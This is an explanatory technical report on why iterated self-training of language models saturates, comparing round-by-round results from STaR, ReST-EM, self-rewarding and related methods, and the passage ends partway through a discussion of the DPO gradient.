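# Why iterated self-training of language models saturates after a few rounds

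## What is iterated self-training, and when has it saturated?

Iterated self-training improves a language model by repeatedly training it on text it has written itself. In each round, the model answers a set of problems, a filter picks out the better answers, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like them. The next round starts with the updated model. The method is appealing partly because expert-written solutions are slow and expensive to collect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), gives another reason, which is that human feedback may no longer help a model much once it comes close to the level of the people teaching it. The survey's definition of self-improvement also requires each round to build on earlier ones, so that progress accumulates.

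Self-training saturates when its gains shrink towards zero over successive rounds. In many published runs, most of the gain comes in the first two or three rounds, and after that the score rises slowly, stays flat or falls. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six methods for 15 rounds each on the same 4-billion-parameter model, and all six improved, levelled off and then got worse.

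### One problem, one round

The researchers have a few thousand word problems, each with its final number but no written solution. Here is an example: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many are left?" The final number is 27.

The round begins with sampling, in which the model writes four solutions, choosing words with some randomness so that the solutions differ. One multiplies 6 by 12 to get 72, subtracts 45 and ends at 27. Another miscalculates the product as 62 and ends at 17. A third stops at 72. The last adds 6 and 12 to get 18, subtracts 18 from 45 and also ends at 27.

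Next, a short program selects the two solutions whose final number is 27. One of them reaches it through nonsensical reasoning, but the program doesn't check the reasoning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that sampling with more randomness produced many more right answers with wrong reasoning, and that training on such solutions kept the model from generalising.

The researchers then fine-tune the model on the remaining solutions. Training presents the problem followed by each kept solution and adjusts the model's weights to make that text more probable. The discarded wrong solutions have no direct effect. The researchers then run the new model on the same few thousand problems. It solves some that the previous model missed, and those are added to the training set for the next round.

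Real runs use more samples. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, drew 32 solutions for each competition mathematics problem and 64 for each programming problem, and kept at most 10 per problem so that easy problems would not swamp the rest. They also give the loop, which they call ReST-EM, a mathematical form. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the current model gives answer y to problem x, and r(x,y) for a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Selection then defines a target distribution

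q(y|x) ∝ r(x,y) · p(y|x),

which is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers deleted and the remainder scaled up to sum to one. Training moves the model towards q.

A model that matched q exactly after one round would solve every training problem it had any chance of solving, so later rounds would be pointless. Real rounds don't achieve this match because the samples are finite and the training is brief. The score researchers care about also comes from problems outside the training set, where matching q exactly does not guarantee correct answers.

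### From Hex to language models

The loop predates its use on language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced it as expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Their "apprentice" was a neural network that picks a move without searching ahead, and their "expert" was a tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations before each move. In each round, the network learned to imitate the search's moves and then guided the search, which made the expert stronger as well. The network could gain no more in one round than the gap between it and the expert. DeepMind independently developed a version of the same idea for its Go program AlphaGo Zero. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) applied it to language models, alternating between training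 and a search for machine-checkable proofs. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR but point out that their expert is fixed. The Hex search grew stronger along with the network, whereas comparing a number with 27 is as powerful a check in round 30 as in round 1.

Later methods relied less and less on information supplied by researchers. STaR needs problems with known answers and takes the model's most likely solution to each. When that solution is wrong, STaR uses rationalization. It gives the model the correct answer as a hint, has it write a justification leading to that answer, and trains it on the justification with the hint removed. ReST-EM also needs known answers or test cases, but it randomly samples many solutions per problem instead of giving hints.

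*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model without known answers. The model writes four responses to an open-ended request and scores each out of five against a written rubric. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to favour the best response over the worst. In self-play methods, the model also writes the problems. In R-Zero, which Wang and colleagues ran, a questioner model writes problems, a solver model answers each several times, and the most frequent answer counts as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward for problems on which about half of the solver's answers agree with that majority. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has the model propose small programming tasks and runs the code to find the right output. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) therefore classes R-Zero as ungrounded and Absolute Zero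 as grounded, though confined to code.

In this report, the verifier is whatever decides which outputs to keep. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, use the word more narrowly, for checks with guarantees of soundness, such as a proof checker, and call a learned or prompted evaluator a judge.

| Family | Who supplies the problems | Verifier | Each round starts from | Old data kept? |
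|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | An existing dataset | Known final answer | The original model | No |
| Expert iteration (as in ReST-EM) | An existing dataset | Known answer or test cases | The original model | No |
| Self-rewarding | A separate, fixed model | The model itself | The last model | No |
| Self-play | The model itself | Majority vote (R-Zero) or code execution (Absolute Zero) | The last model | R-Zero no, Absolute Zero yes |

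Each round can start from the original model or from the model the last round produced. Restarting from the original carries forward only what is in the new training data, while continuing from the last model carries forward everything in its weights, including any flaws it has learned. Singh and colleagues tried both on programming problems. The two methods scored similarly on the training benchmark's own test set, but restarting did clearly better on a different set of programming problems.

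Researchers vary these settings. In the Hex experiment, the batch version discarded old moves each round, while the online version kept either all of them or a buffer of recent ones, and learned substantially faster.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Most of the evidence comes as one of two scores. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

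pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

For a problem with p = 0.1, pass@1 is 10%, pass@8 is 57% and pass@64 is 99.9%. At p = 0.01, pass@64 is only 47%.

The formula applies to individual problems, and using it on a benchmark average gives badly wrong results. Wang and colleagues measured pass@1 and pass@8 on 500 held-out problems, and the R-Zero model's best pass@1 was 43.0%. If every problem had p = 0.43, pass@8 would be 98.9%, but they measured 75.4%. The model solved some problems nearly always and others almost never, and eight tries are usually not enough to solve one of the latter.

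Pass@k also determines which problems the loop can train on, because a problem adds no training data until at least one sample is correct. If each sample has a probability p = 0.01 of being correct, a problem with 32 samples has a 27% chance of entering the training set in a given round.

Pass@1 and pass@8 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, one that the model solves half the time and another that it solves one time in ten. Average pass@1 is 30% and average pass@8 is 78%. After some rounds of self-training, the model solves the easier problem nine times in ten but the harder one only one time in a hundred. Average pass@1 has risen to 45.5%, but average pass@8, which matters to someone who can sample eight answers and check them, has fallen to 54%.

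Self-training can lower pass@k at large k, but does not always. Such a drop is one sign of falling output diversity, meaning the model's answers to a given problem have become more alike. Singh and colleagues found that their self-trained model beat the original at every k they tested, usually by the most at k = 1.

### Shrinking gains, plateau and reversal

Saturation can mean shrinking gains, a plateau, or a reversal. When gains shrink, as in a score that goes 40, 50, 54, 55, another round might still be worth running. In a plateau, further rounds leave the score unchanged within noise. In a reversal, further rounds lower the score, or raise one measure while lowering another. The self-rewarding run of Yuan and colleagues was a mixed reversal, in which the win rate on an instruction-following benchmark rose every round while the score on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

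Many papers measure accuracy too imprecisely to tell a plateau from a slow gain or a slow decline. On a 500-problem test with one answer per problem and accuracy near 43%, the standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A single run of such a test could not establish the 0.7-point gain in pass@1 between rounds 3 and 4 of the R-Zero run, although averaging over eight answers per problem, as Wang and colleagues did, narrows the error somewhat. The model's 14-point loss between rounds 4 and 15 is much larger than this error.

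*EvoCoT* (2025), which has the model generate its own reasoning chains from given questions and answers, shows why it can be hard to tell whether self-training has saturated. One 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 51.2 to 53.5, then fell to 52.9 in the third round. The experiment ended there, so the drop could be part of a plateau or the start of a decline.

### Why "three rounds" is not a fixed quantity

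A round has no standard size, so the papers' round counts don't establish that self-training lasts about three rounds. In STaR, the first round had 40 training steps and each later round had 20% more. On that schedule the 30th round has about 7,900 steps, nearly two hundred times as many as the first. In their grade-school mathematics run, Zelikman and colleagues stopped increasing the number of steps after the 30th round to limit training time, and they reported results after 36 rounds. Round size also varied within the Hex experiment. Its batch version ran three rounds of 243,000 moves each, while one online version created 24,300 moves per round, so ten of its rounds produced as much new data as one batch round. As rounds shrink further, the loop approaches online reinforcement learning, which draws fresh answers from the current model at nearly every update.

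Rounds also differ within a single run. Yuan and colleagues trained on 3,964 preference pairs in one round and 6,942 in the next. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) drew 5,000 prompts for each of its four rounds, but trained the model to both answer and judge in the first two rounds and only to answer in the last two.

Compute is hardly a better common measure. *StudyBench* (2026) profiled five self-improvement loops on one 8-billion-parameter model. Two of them left the model's weights unchanged and altered only what it uses when answering. The loop that used the least compute took 8 GPU-hours in total, while R-Zero took 614. Every loop reached a noisy plateau or declined in its late phase, and the one with the highest plateau did not use the most compute.

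Papers also number their iterations differently. Yuan and colleagues' iteration 1 is ordinary supervised training on human-written seed data, so their three iterations contain only two rounds on self-generated data. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, iteration 1 already uses pairs that the model generated. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) starts counting after an initial round of DPO and equates Yuan and colleagues' three iterations with two of its own. Its scores drop at its third iteration, which would be the fourth in Yuan and colleagues' numbering, so the drop doesn't contradict their finding that the model still improves at iteration 3.

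Whether a paper shows saturation also depends on when the researchers stopped. Yuan and colleagues write that they "only ran three iterations in a single setting", and *EvoCoT* went no further than three either. A run that ends while the score is still rising can't show where it would have flattened. In the R-Zero run of Wang and colleagues, pass@1 was still rising at round 3, so a paper that stopped there would have reported steady improvement, but the method went on to lose a third of its accuracy. In their CommonsenseQA experiments, Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until performance saturated and reported the best result, which is sensible for presenting a method but hides any decline after the peak.

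Finally, gains must shrink as a score approaches 100%, even if the loop still works. If every round removes half of the remaining errors, accuracy goes from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 97.5%, so each gain is half the previous one although the loop is equally effective each time. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems, the 4-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues used scored 87.9% before any self-training, which left about 12 points to gain across all rounds. The practical ceiling can also be below 100%. CommonsenseQA, the multiple-choice benchmark in the STaR experiments, contains typos and ambiguous questions, and people score about 89% on it. A model that levels off near that score may already be answering the questions that have a defensible answer.

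## What happened round by round when the correct answers were known?

Tasks with known answers show saturation most clearly, because the shrinking gains can't be caused by a deteriorating verifier. The main studies of this kind appeared between 2022 and early 2025. Their models are now far behind the best, so the scores are of historical interest, but the way the gains fell from round to round is still relevant to why self-training saturates. Unless stated otherwise, scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single answer by always choosing the most probable next word.

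### Weak models improved for many rounds

Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that could barely do the tasks at first. In each round, the model sees a few worked examples and writes one solution to every training problem. It then gets hints for the problems it failed, a step called rationalization. For example, one multiple-choice question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint is the word "CORRECT" next to "grocery cart".

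Ordinary sampling draws a solution r from p(r|x), where x is the problem. Rationalization draws r from p(r|x,y), where y is the correct answer, and this distribution puts much more probability on solutions that reach y.

One of the tasks was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with each column and carry written out. GPT-J's accuracy began below 1% on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. One round with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit sums to 32%, and after 16 rounds accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%. Without rationalization, the model stayed poor at each length until it was good at the one before, because it could train only on sums it already got right. Zelikman and colleagues also introduced longer sums around the 20th round of a run. Accuracy on the original lengths quickly improved, and the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which were longer than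 any it had trained on. Training also became less stable, for reasons they could not identify.

Rationalization helped less on the other tasks. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples, 68.8% after STaR without rationalization and 72.5% with it. On GSM8K, it rose from 3.1% to 10.1% in 36 rounds without rationalization, then to 10.7% after 10 more rounds with it. That 0.6-point gain is smaller than the standard error of about 0.8 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Hints led to solutions for only 0.5% of the training problems, and even at the end the model was training on less than 29% of the problems. Singh and colleagues tried rationalization in preliminary experiments for ReST-EM but left it out because it produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

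In a later study, accuracy started almost as low and levelled off after far fewer rounds. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, ran expert iteration on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. On GSM8K, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 5% to 31% and the larger model's from 3% to 40%. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 6% to 58% and the larger model's from 5% to 69%. Accuracy stopped rising after five rounds according to the paper's text, but after four according to a chart caption for GSM8K.

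STaR took more rounds, 36, mostly because each round was smaller. Havrilla and colleagues drew 96 solutions to each of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, or about 720,000 solutions per round. At one solution per problem, STaR's 36 rounds add up to only about 270,000. When Havrilla and colleagues cut the number of samples per problem from 96 to 4, the loop took more rounds to level off but used far fewer solutions in total, and its final accuracy was only a few percentage points lower.

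### Competent models gained most at the start

Havrilla and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with two models that had first trained on the human-written solutions, which brought their accuracy to 41% and 48%. Two rounds of expert iteration raised it to 48% and 53%, and further rounds added nothing. Each round kept the correct solutions from earlier rounds, removed duplicates and retrained from the pretrained model, so neither lost data nor accumulated damage to the weights explains the plateau.

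They also trained the same models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of online reinforcement learning. The smaller model reached 44% and the larger one 51%. Adding a learned model that scores solutions raised the smaller model to 46% but didn't improve the larger one, and partial credit for intermediate steps didn't help. Although the two training methods are quite different, their final scores were within a few points of each other. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither method explored much beyond what the models could already write.

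Their pass@96 scores give this some support. Expert iteration raised the smaller model's pass@96 from 72% to 80%, but a model with half as much supervised training already scored 76%. About half of the apparent gain in what the model could solve therefore made up for a loss caused by the longer supervised training.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, got much more out of the first round by also learning from wrong answers, which STaR and ReST-EM throw away. Their model was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In each round on GSM8K it wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the researchers paired right solutions with wrong ones, about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in all. They added the human-written solution to the right ones so that every problem had at least one. Training then minimised, for each pair of a right solution w and a wrong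 solution l,

loss = −log σ( β log[M(w)/M_t(w)] − β log[M(l)/M_t(l)] ) − α log M(w) / |w|.

M(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to w, M_t is the model from the previous round, |w| is the solution's length, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constants α and β set the strength of the two parts. The first part is the standard DPO loss, which falls when the gap between w and l widens. The gap can widen even if both become less probable, as long as l drops faster, and in GSM8K runs with DPO alone the right solutions did become less probable. The second part prevents this by rewarding the model for making w more probable. After one round, accuracy was 73.1% with the second part and 61.8% without it. Fine-tuning on the right solutions alone, as in the first round of STaR, gave 65.2%.

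The score rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6% over the four rounds, gains of 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. The standard error on the GSM8K test is about 1.1 points here, so the fourth gain is too small to distinguish from no gain.

The gains shrank faster than the number of errors left to fix. The first round removed 39% of the remaining errors, the second 18%, the third 14% and the fourth 3%. These percentages would have been roughly constant if the loop had been equally effective each time. The evidence is stronger on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 12.5% to 17.7%, 19.9% and 20.8%. The gains there fell from 5.2 points to 2.2 and then 0.9 even though almost four-fifths of the test problems remained unsolved, so a ceiling on the benchmark can't explain the decline.

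Pang and colleagues suggest that the limit comes from reusing the same training problems every round, but they didn't test this by adding new ones. From the third round on, they sampled with more randomness, hoping to get enough wrong answers to pair with correct ones, so the later gains don't come from exactly the same procedure as the earlier ones.

ReST-EM showed a similar pattern on MATH. The larger PaLM 2 model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, and Singh and colleagues describe the improvements after the first round as small. They report total gains of 6.34 points for this model and 5.94 for a smaller one. The gains were largest on problems the original model solved 25% to 75% of the time. They were smaller on problems it solved less often, because it produced few correct samples for them, and on problems it nearly always solved, because there was little room to improve.

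Singh and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost other abilities as it improved at mathematics. They saw no major drop on any of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning problems. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, the model beat every other model in their comparison except GPT-4.

### Whether the rounds matter or only the extra data

Later rounds use more training data and an updated model, so a single round with more data might provide some of their benefit. Singh and colleagues tested this by drawing three times as many solutions per MATH problem from the original model and training on them once. That model scored 40.3%, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Three rounds therefore beat one large round by 1.6 points with about the same number of samples.

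That advantage is small. On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, before counting differences between training runs. Singh and colleagues saw signs of such differences when training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000. Repeating the runs to measure the variation would have cost too much.

The same check on GSM8K gave a larger gap. Pang and colleagues reached 74.8% by doubling the number of pairs in a single round, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. Doubling the data gave 1.7 of the 4.9 points that the second round added. Their second round also continued training from the first model for up to 5,000 more steps, so part of the remaining 3.2 points could come from longer training. The ReST-EM check has less of this problem because every round restarts from the original model. Together, the two experiments make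 it likely that fresh samples from a better model help in round two, though less than the first round's samples did.

Singh and colleagues compared training on model-written solutions with training on human-written ones. They took about 5,000 MATH questions for which the model had found at least one correct solution, and used one solution to each. The model-written solutions gave better results. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write anyway.

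In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained the smaller PaLM 2 model on solutions written by the larger one. The smaller model performed better than it had after self-training, so self-training had stopped short of the model's limit. They attributed the improvement to coverage, because the larger model had solved more of the training questions.

### The reversal on programming problems

Results did get worse in one ReST-EM experiment, which used the introductory problems of APPS, a programming benchmark, and a verifier that ran each program against test cases. Most of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered accuracy on the APPS test problems while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Scores also fell on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning the model was learning features of the training problems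 that don't carry over to new ones.

The theory behind ReST-EM allows exactly this outcome. Singh and colleagues derive the method from expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. For a training problem x, the model's chance of success is the sum of p(y|x) over all right answers y. For any distribution q that includes only right answers,

log(chance of solving x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ p),

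where KL(q ‖ p) measures how far the model's distribution p is from q, and is zero when they match. The expectation step picks the q that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. That is the distribution q ∝ r · p introduced earlier, the model's own answers with the wrong ones deleted, and it makes the two sides equal. The maximisation step then holds q fixed and changes the model to make

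E_q[log p(y|x)]

as large as possible, which amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the kept solutions.

Neither step can lower the right-hand side, so if both were exact, the model's log probability of success, summed over the training problems, could never fall from one round to the next. Real rounds only approximate the steps. More importantly, the derivation covers only the training problems. It is consistent with the steady rise in training score that Singh and colleagues observed on both MATH and APPS, but it doesn't constrain the test score.

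The overfitting explanation fits the dataset sizes, since the gains reversed on APPS, which had 2,342 training problems to MATH's 7,500. But the two datasets also differ in subject and verifier, and the training and test curves that Singh and colleagues compare come from different models. A program may also pass its test cases without being correct, and training on such programs could lower test scores without any overfitting to the problems.

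Each round restarts from the original model, so the round-two model can't inherit memorised solutions through its weights. The algorithm also stops each round's training once the reward on separate validation problems stops improving. Any overfitting that carries over between rounds has to come through the new training data. The model that writes this data has already been fitted to the same problems, so overfitting could carry over this way, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

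Singh and colleagues varied the number of MATH questions, but only for a single round. Even 1,000 questions gave a significant gain, and gains generally grew with more questions. This shows that the number of problems affects how much a model gains from one round, but not whether having few problems causes those gains to reverse in round two. A direct test would run several rounds on sets of different sizes and check whether gains reverse sooner on the smaller ones.

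The other studies suggest that a fixed set of problems needn't lead to a reversal within a few rounds. Pang and colleagues reused about 7,500 GSM8K problems for four rounds and continued from the last model each time, which should make overfitting more likely, but the test score never fell. Their run on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, shows that a fixed set can also run out of useful examples. The number of training pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer gave any wrong answers to many of the training questions, even though it still got 13% of the test questions wrong. Conversely, problems the model never solves provide no correct samples to train on.

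It is reasonable to suspect overfitting on APPS, mainly because the gap between training and test scores widened. Overfitting explains the GSM8K and MATH runs less well, because their test scores flattened without falling.

### Adding a search that improves with the model

These loops lack an advantage of the original expert iteration on Hex, whose expert got stronger as the network did. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restored this advantage for mathematics in *rStar-Math*. They ran four rounds on 747,000 word problems with known answers, about a hundred times as many as in MATH's training set. In each round they trained two small models, one to write solutions and another to score the individual steps.

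The search builds a tree in which the problem is the root and each branch is a possible next step. The model writes each step as a sentence together with a piece of Python code, and the search discards any step whose code fails to run. It then extends the remaining steps until they reach a final answer. A right answer adds 1 to the total q(s) of every step s on the path, and a wrong one subtracts 1. If a step has been on ten completed paths and seven of them ended correctly, its total is 7 − 3 = 4, and its average value Q(s) is 0.4. To decide which step to explore next, the search picks the one with the highest

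Q(s) + c √( ln N_parent / N(s) ),

where N(s) is the number of visits to the step, N_parent is the number of visits to the step before it, and c is a constant. The first term favours steps that have led to right answers, and the second favours steps that the search has rarely tried.

These values are too noisy to rank one good step above another, but they separate good steps from bad ones fairly well. Guan and colleagues therefore train the scoring model on pairs of steps. At each point in a solution, they take the two highest-valued and the two lowest-valued steps, provided the high ones led to right answers and the low ones to wrong answers. The scoring model learns to rate the high ones above the low ones.

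In the first two rounds, the search relies only on final answers, because the scoring model doesn't exist yet or isn't accurate enough. From the third round on, the scoring model gives each new step a starting value, so the search can favor promising steps before it has completed many paths. This helps it find solutions to harder problems. A finished solution still counts as right only if it matches the known answer.

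With this system, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, went from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, and the much weaker Phi3-mini went from 41.4% to 86.4%. These gains overstate what self-training alone achieved, because the starting score is for the model by itself, while the final score is for a trained model that explores 64 candidate solutions per problem with a trained scorer to guide it. Generating more answers can raise scores considerably without further training. Before any self-training, taking the most common of 32 answers raised the Llama 2 model of Pang and colleagues from 55.6% to 70.7% on GSM8K, nearly as much as their first round of training did. In rStar-Math, eight candidate solutions already gave 89.4%, so the other 56 added little, but 89.4% is still not the trained model's score when it answers alone.

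Guan and colleagues report that every round produced a stronger model, a more reliable scorer and better solutions to harder problems. This fits the idea that a growing expert makes the loop last longer, but it fits the overfitting explanation equally well, since they also had far more problems than the other studies.

### The rounds side by side

The table gives percentage accuracy, with each run's starting score first. Scores separated by a slash are for the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models. Figures in brackets are the gain in that round.

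| Run | Model | Verifier | Rounds | Scores | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues, addition | GPT-J | Known sum | 16 | Two-digit sums: below 1, then 32 after round 1; all lengths: 89.5 after round 16 | High accuracy |
| Zelikman and colleagues, CommonsenseQA | GPT-J | Known answer | Until saturation | 36.6; best 72.5 | Saturated |
| Zelikman and colleagues, GSM8K | GPT-J | Known answer | 36, then 10 with rationalization | 3.1; 10.1; 10.7 | Last gain within noise |
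| Singh and colleagues, MATH | PaLM 2-L | Known answer | 3 | 41 after round 2; 41.9 after round 3 (+0.9) | Shrinking gains |
| Singh and colleagues, APPS | PaLM 2-S* and PaLM 2-L | Test cases | At least 2 | Reported gains of 5.6 (S*) and 6.4 (L) | Reversal in round 2 |
| Havrilla and colleagues, GSM8K, after supervised training | Llama 2, 7B/13B | Known answer | 2 to the peak | 41/48; 48/53 | Plateau |
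| Havrilla and colleagues, GSM8K, without it | Llama 2, 7B/13B | Known answer | 4 or 5 | 5/3; 31/40 | Plateau |
| Havrilla and colleagues, SVAMP, without it | Llama 2, 7B/13B | Known answer | 5 | 6/5; 58/69 | Plateau |
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | Llama 2 70B Chat | Known answer | 4 | 55.6; 73.1 (+17.5); 78.0 (+4.9); 81.1 (+3.1); 81.6 (+0.5) | Last gain within noise |
| Pang and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | Llama 2 70B Chat | Known answer | 3 | 77.8; 84.8 (+7.0); 86.2 (+1.4); 86.7 (+0.5) | Last gain within noise |
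| Pang and colleagues, MATH | Llama 2 70B Chat | Known answer | 3 | 12.5; 17.7 (+5.2); 19.9 (+2.2); 20.8 (+0.9) | Shrinking gains |
| Guan and colleagues, MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Known answer, with a learned step scorer | 4 | 58.8 alone; 90.0 with search | Still improving, by their account |

In the three runs by Pang and colleagues, the first round supplied 67% of the total gain on GSM8K, 79% on ARC-Challenge and 63% on MATH. On APPS, later training undid part of the first round's gain. In the addition runs, useful progress continued long after round one, because mastering sums of one length made the next length solvable. A model that starts near zero can keep making new problems solvable in this way, but one that starts at 50% or 80% already solves most of the problems it will learn from.

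Among these studies, performance rose and then fell only in the APPS experiment, but the others had little opportunity to show a decline. Havrilla and colleagues stopped when validation accuracy levelled off, and Pang and colleagues stopped after three or four rounds. When Wang and colleagues ran STaR for a fixed 15 rounds, its performance also declined.

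## What happened when the model judged its own answers?

Many requests that people send to a language model, such as writing a cover letter or explaining tides, have no known answer that a program can check the response against. Self-rewarding methods get around this by having the model grade its own answers. When improvement slows in such a loop, the cause may be the model's grading as well as its learning.

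### One round of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples, so that it could both write answers and grade them. The grading examples also depended on human judgement. To produce them, a model trained only on the answers graded responses that people had already ranked, and the researchers kept the gradings that reproduced the human order.

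In each later round, a separate model writes new requests. The model in training writes four answers to each request and uses a grading prompt to give each answer up to five points. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the third for usefully answering the basic elements of the question, and the fifth for showing expert knowledge without unnecessary information. Grades vary between attempts, so the model grades every answer three times and the researchers average the grades.

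Suppose the four averages are 4.33, 3.67, 3.67 and 2. The first answer becomes the preferred one and the last becomes the rejected one, while the middle two go unused. If all four averages are equal, the request yields no pair.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The trained model writes and grades the answers for the next round.

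The model did not improve when Yuan and colleagues added only the best answers to the training data; it also needed the rejected ones. The wording of the grading prompt also strongly affected the model's judgments. Before any training on grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the additive prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that offered five quality levels as multiple choice.

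### Two self-judged rounds and no plateau

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model's win rate was 9.94% after supervised training, which the paper counts as iteration 1. It rose to 15.38% after the first self-judged round and 20.44% after the second, gains of 5.4 and 5.1 points. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the model scored 6.78, 7.01 and 7.25 after the same three iterations.

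The run ended after three iterations, so it did not show a plateau. Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to saturate in realistic settings but did not measure where. The two rounds produced nearly equal gains, but the second used 75% more preference pairs than the first, so the gains don't show that the rounds were equally effective.

Some of the gain may come from longer answers, since automatic judges tend to score these higher and the average answer length more than doubled between the first and third iterations. In a small blind comparison on 50 requests, however, the researchers also rated the later models higher, as GPT-4 had. Accuracy fell on some other tests, from 57.5% to 53.1% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed.

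The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% after the first self-judged round and 81.7% after the second, even though neither round added grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading improved because it is a kind of instruction-following. The human-based grading examples used before the loop began had raised agreement by 13.6 points, compared with 3 points for the two self-judged rounds together.

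### Training the judge as well

If a model's answers improve faster than its grading, its grades may stop being a useful guide. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues tested this explanation by also training the model to grade better. They compared their method with the plain self-rewarding loop over four rounds, using Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Their method has the model write 11 separate gradings of each answer. For every request, the researchers pick the answer whose grades vary most. The model then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing the gradings of that answer two at a time to decide which follows the rubric better. The researchers convert the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the chance that grading m beats grading n is

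1 / (1 + e^−(ε_m − ε_n)),

and ε is a grading's rating. The highest- and lowest-rated gradings form a DPO pair. Training on these pairs teaches the model to grade, while ordinary pairs of answers teach it to answer.

Both versions of the loop also controlled answer length. The researchers chose the shortest answer with nearly the top score as the preferred one and the longest answer with nearly the lowest score as the rejected one.

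Over four rounds, the plain loop raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.5% to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and then 35.5%. With judge training, the win rate rose to 27.9%, 32.7%, 35.5% and then 39.4%, so the fourth round still added 3.9 points. In this comparison, the plain loop's gains grew for three rounds and nearly disappeared only in the fourth, although the paper's abstract describes earlier methods as suffering "rapid saturation". A win rate near 35% on 805 requests has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the stall might have either continued or ended with another round.

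On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, the plain loop fell from 28.2% to 27.3% in the fourth round, while the loop with judge training rose from 27.6% to 29.1%. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 points either way, which is larger than either change.

It is also unclear whether better judging explains the difference. Wu and colleagues had each model choose the best and worst of seven answers and compared its choices with GPT-4's. In round two, the model with judge training agreed with GPT-4 61.6% of the time, and the model without it 54.9%. By round four, the figures were 64.5% and 64.4%. On a fixed set of 170 pairs, the model with judge training led 57.4% to 53.0% at the end, but each figure has a standard error of almost 4 points. Better grading in round two may have helped the model learn more from the middle rounds, but the experiment doesn't separate this from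 other effects of training on grading pairs.

Judge training also made the meta-judge prefer whichever grading had the higher score. It chose that grading in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. The model's average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers concluded that this drift towards high grades had made the scores saturate sooner.

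### Pairs that become too similar

Even a perfect judge provides little training signal when the two answers it compares are nearly equal in quality. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced the slowdown to this problem in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones, and the difference that DPO learns from gets smaller. They ran the plain loop on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, grade the pairs. The gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike.

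The DPO gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, shows why this matters. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it is

−β (1 − σ(r)) × (∇log M(w) − ∇log M(l)).

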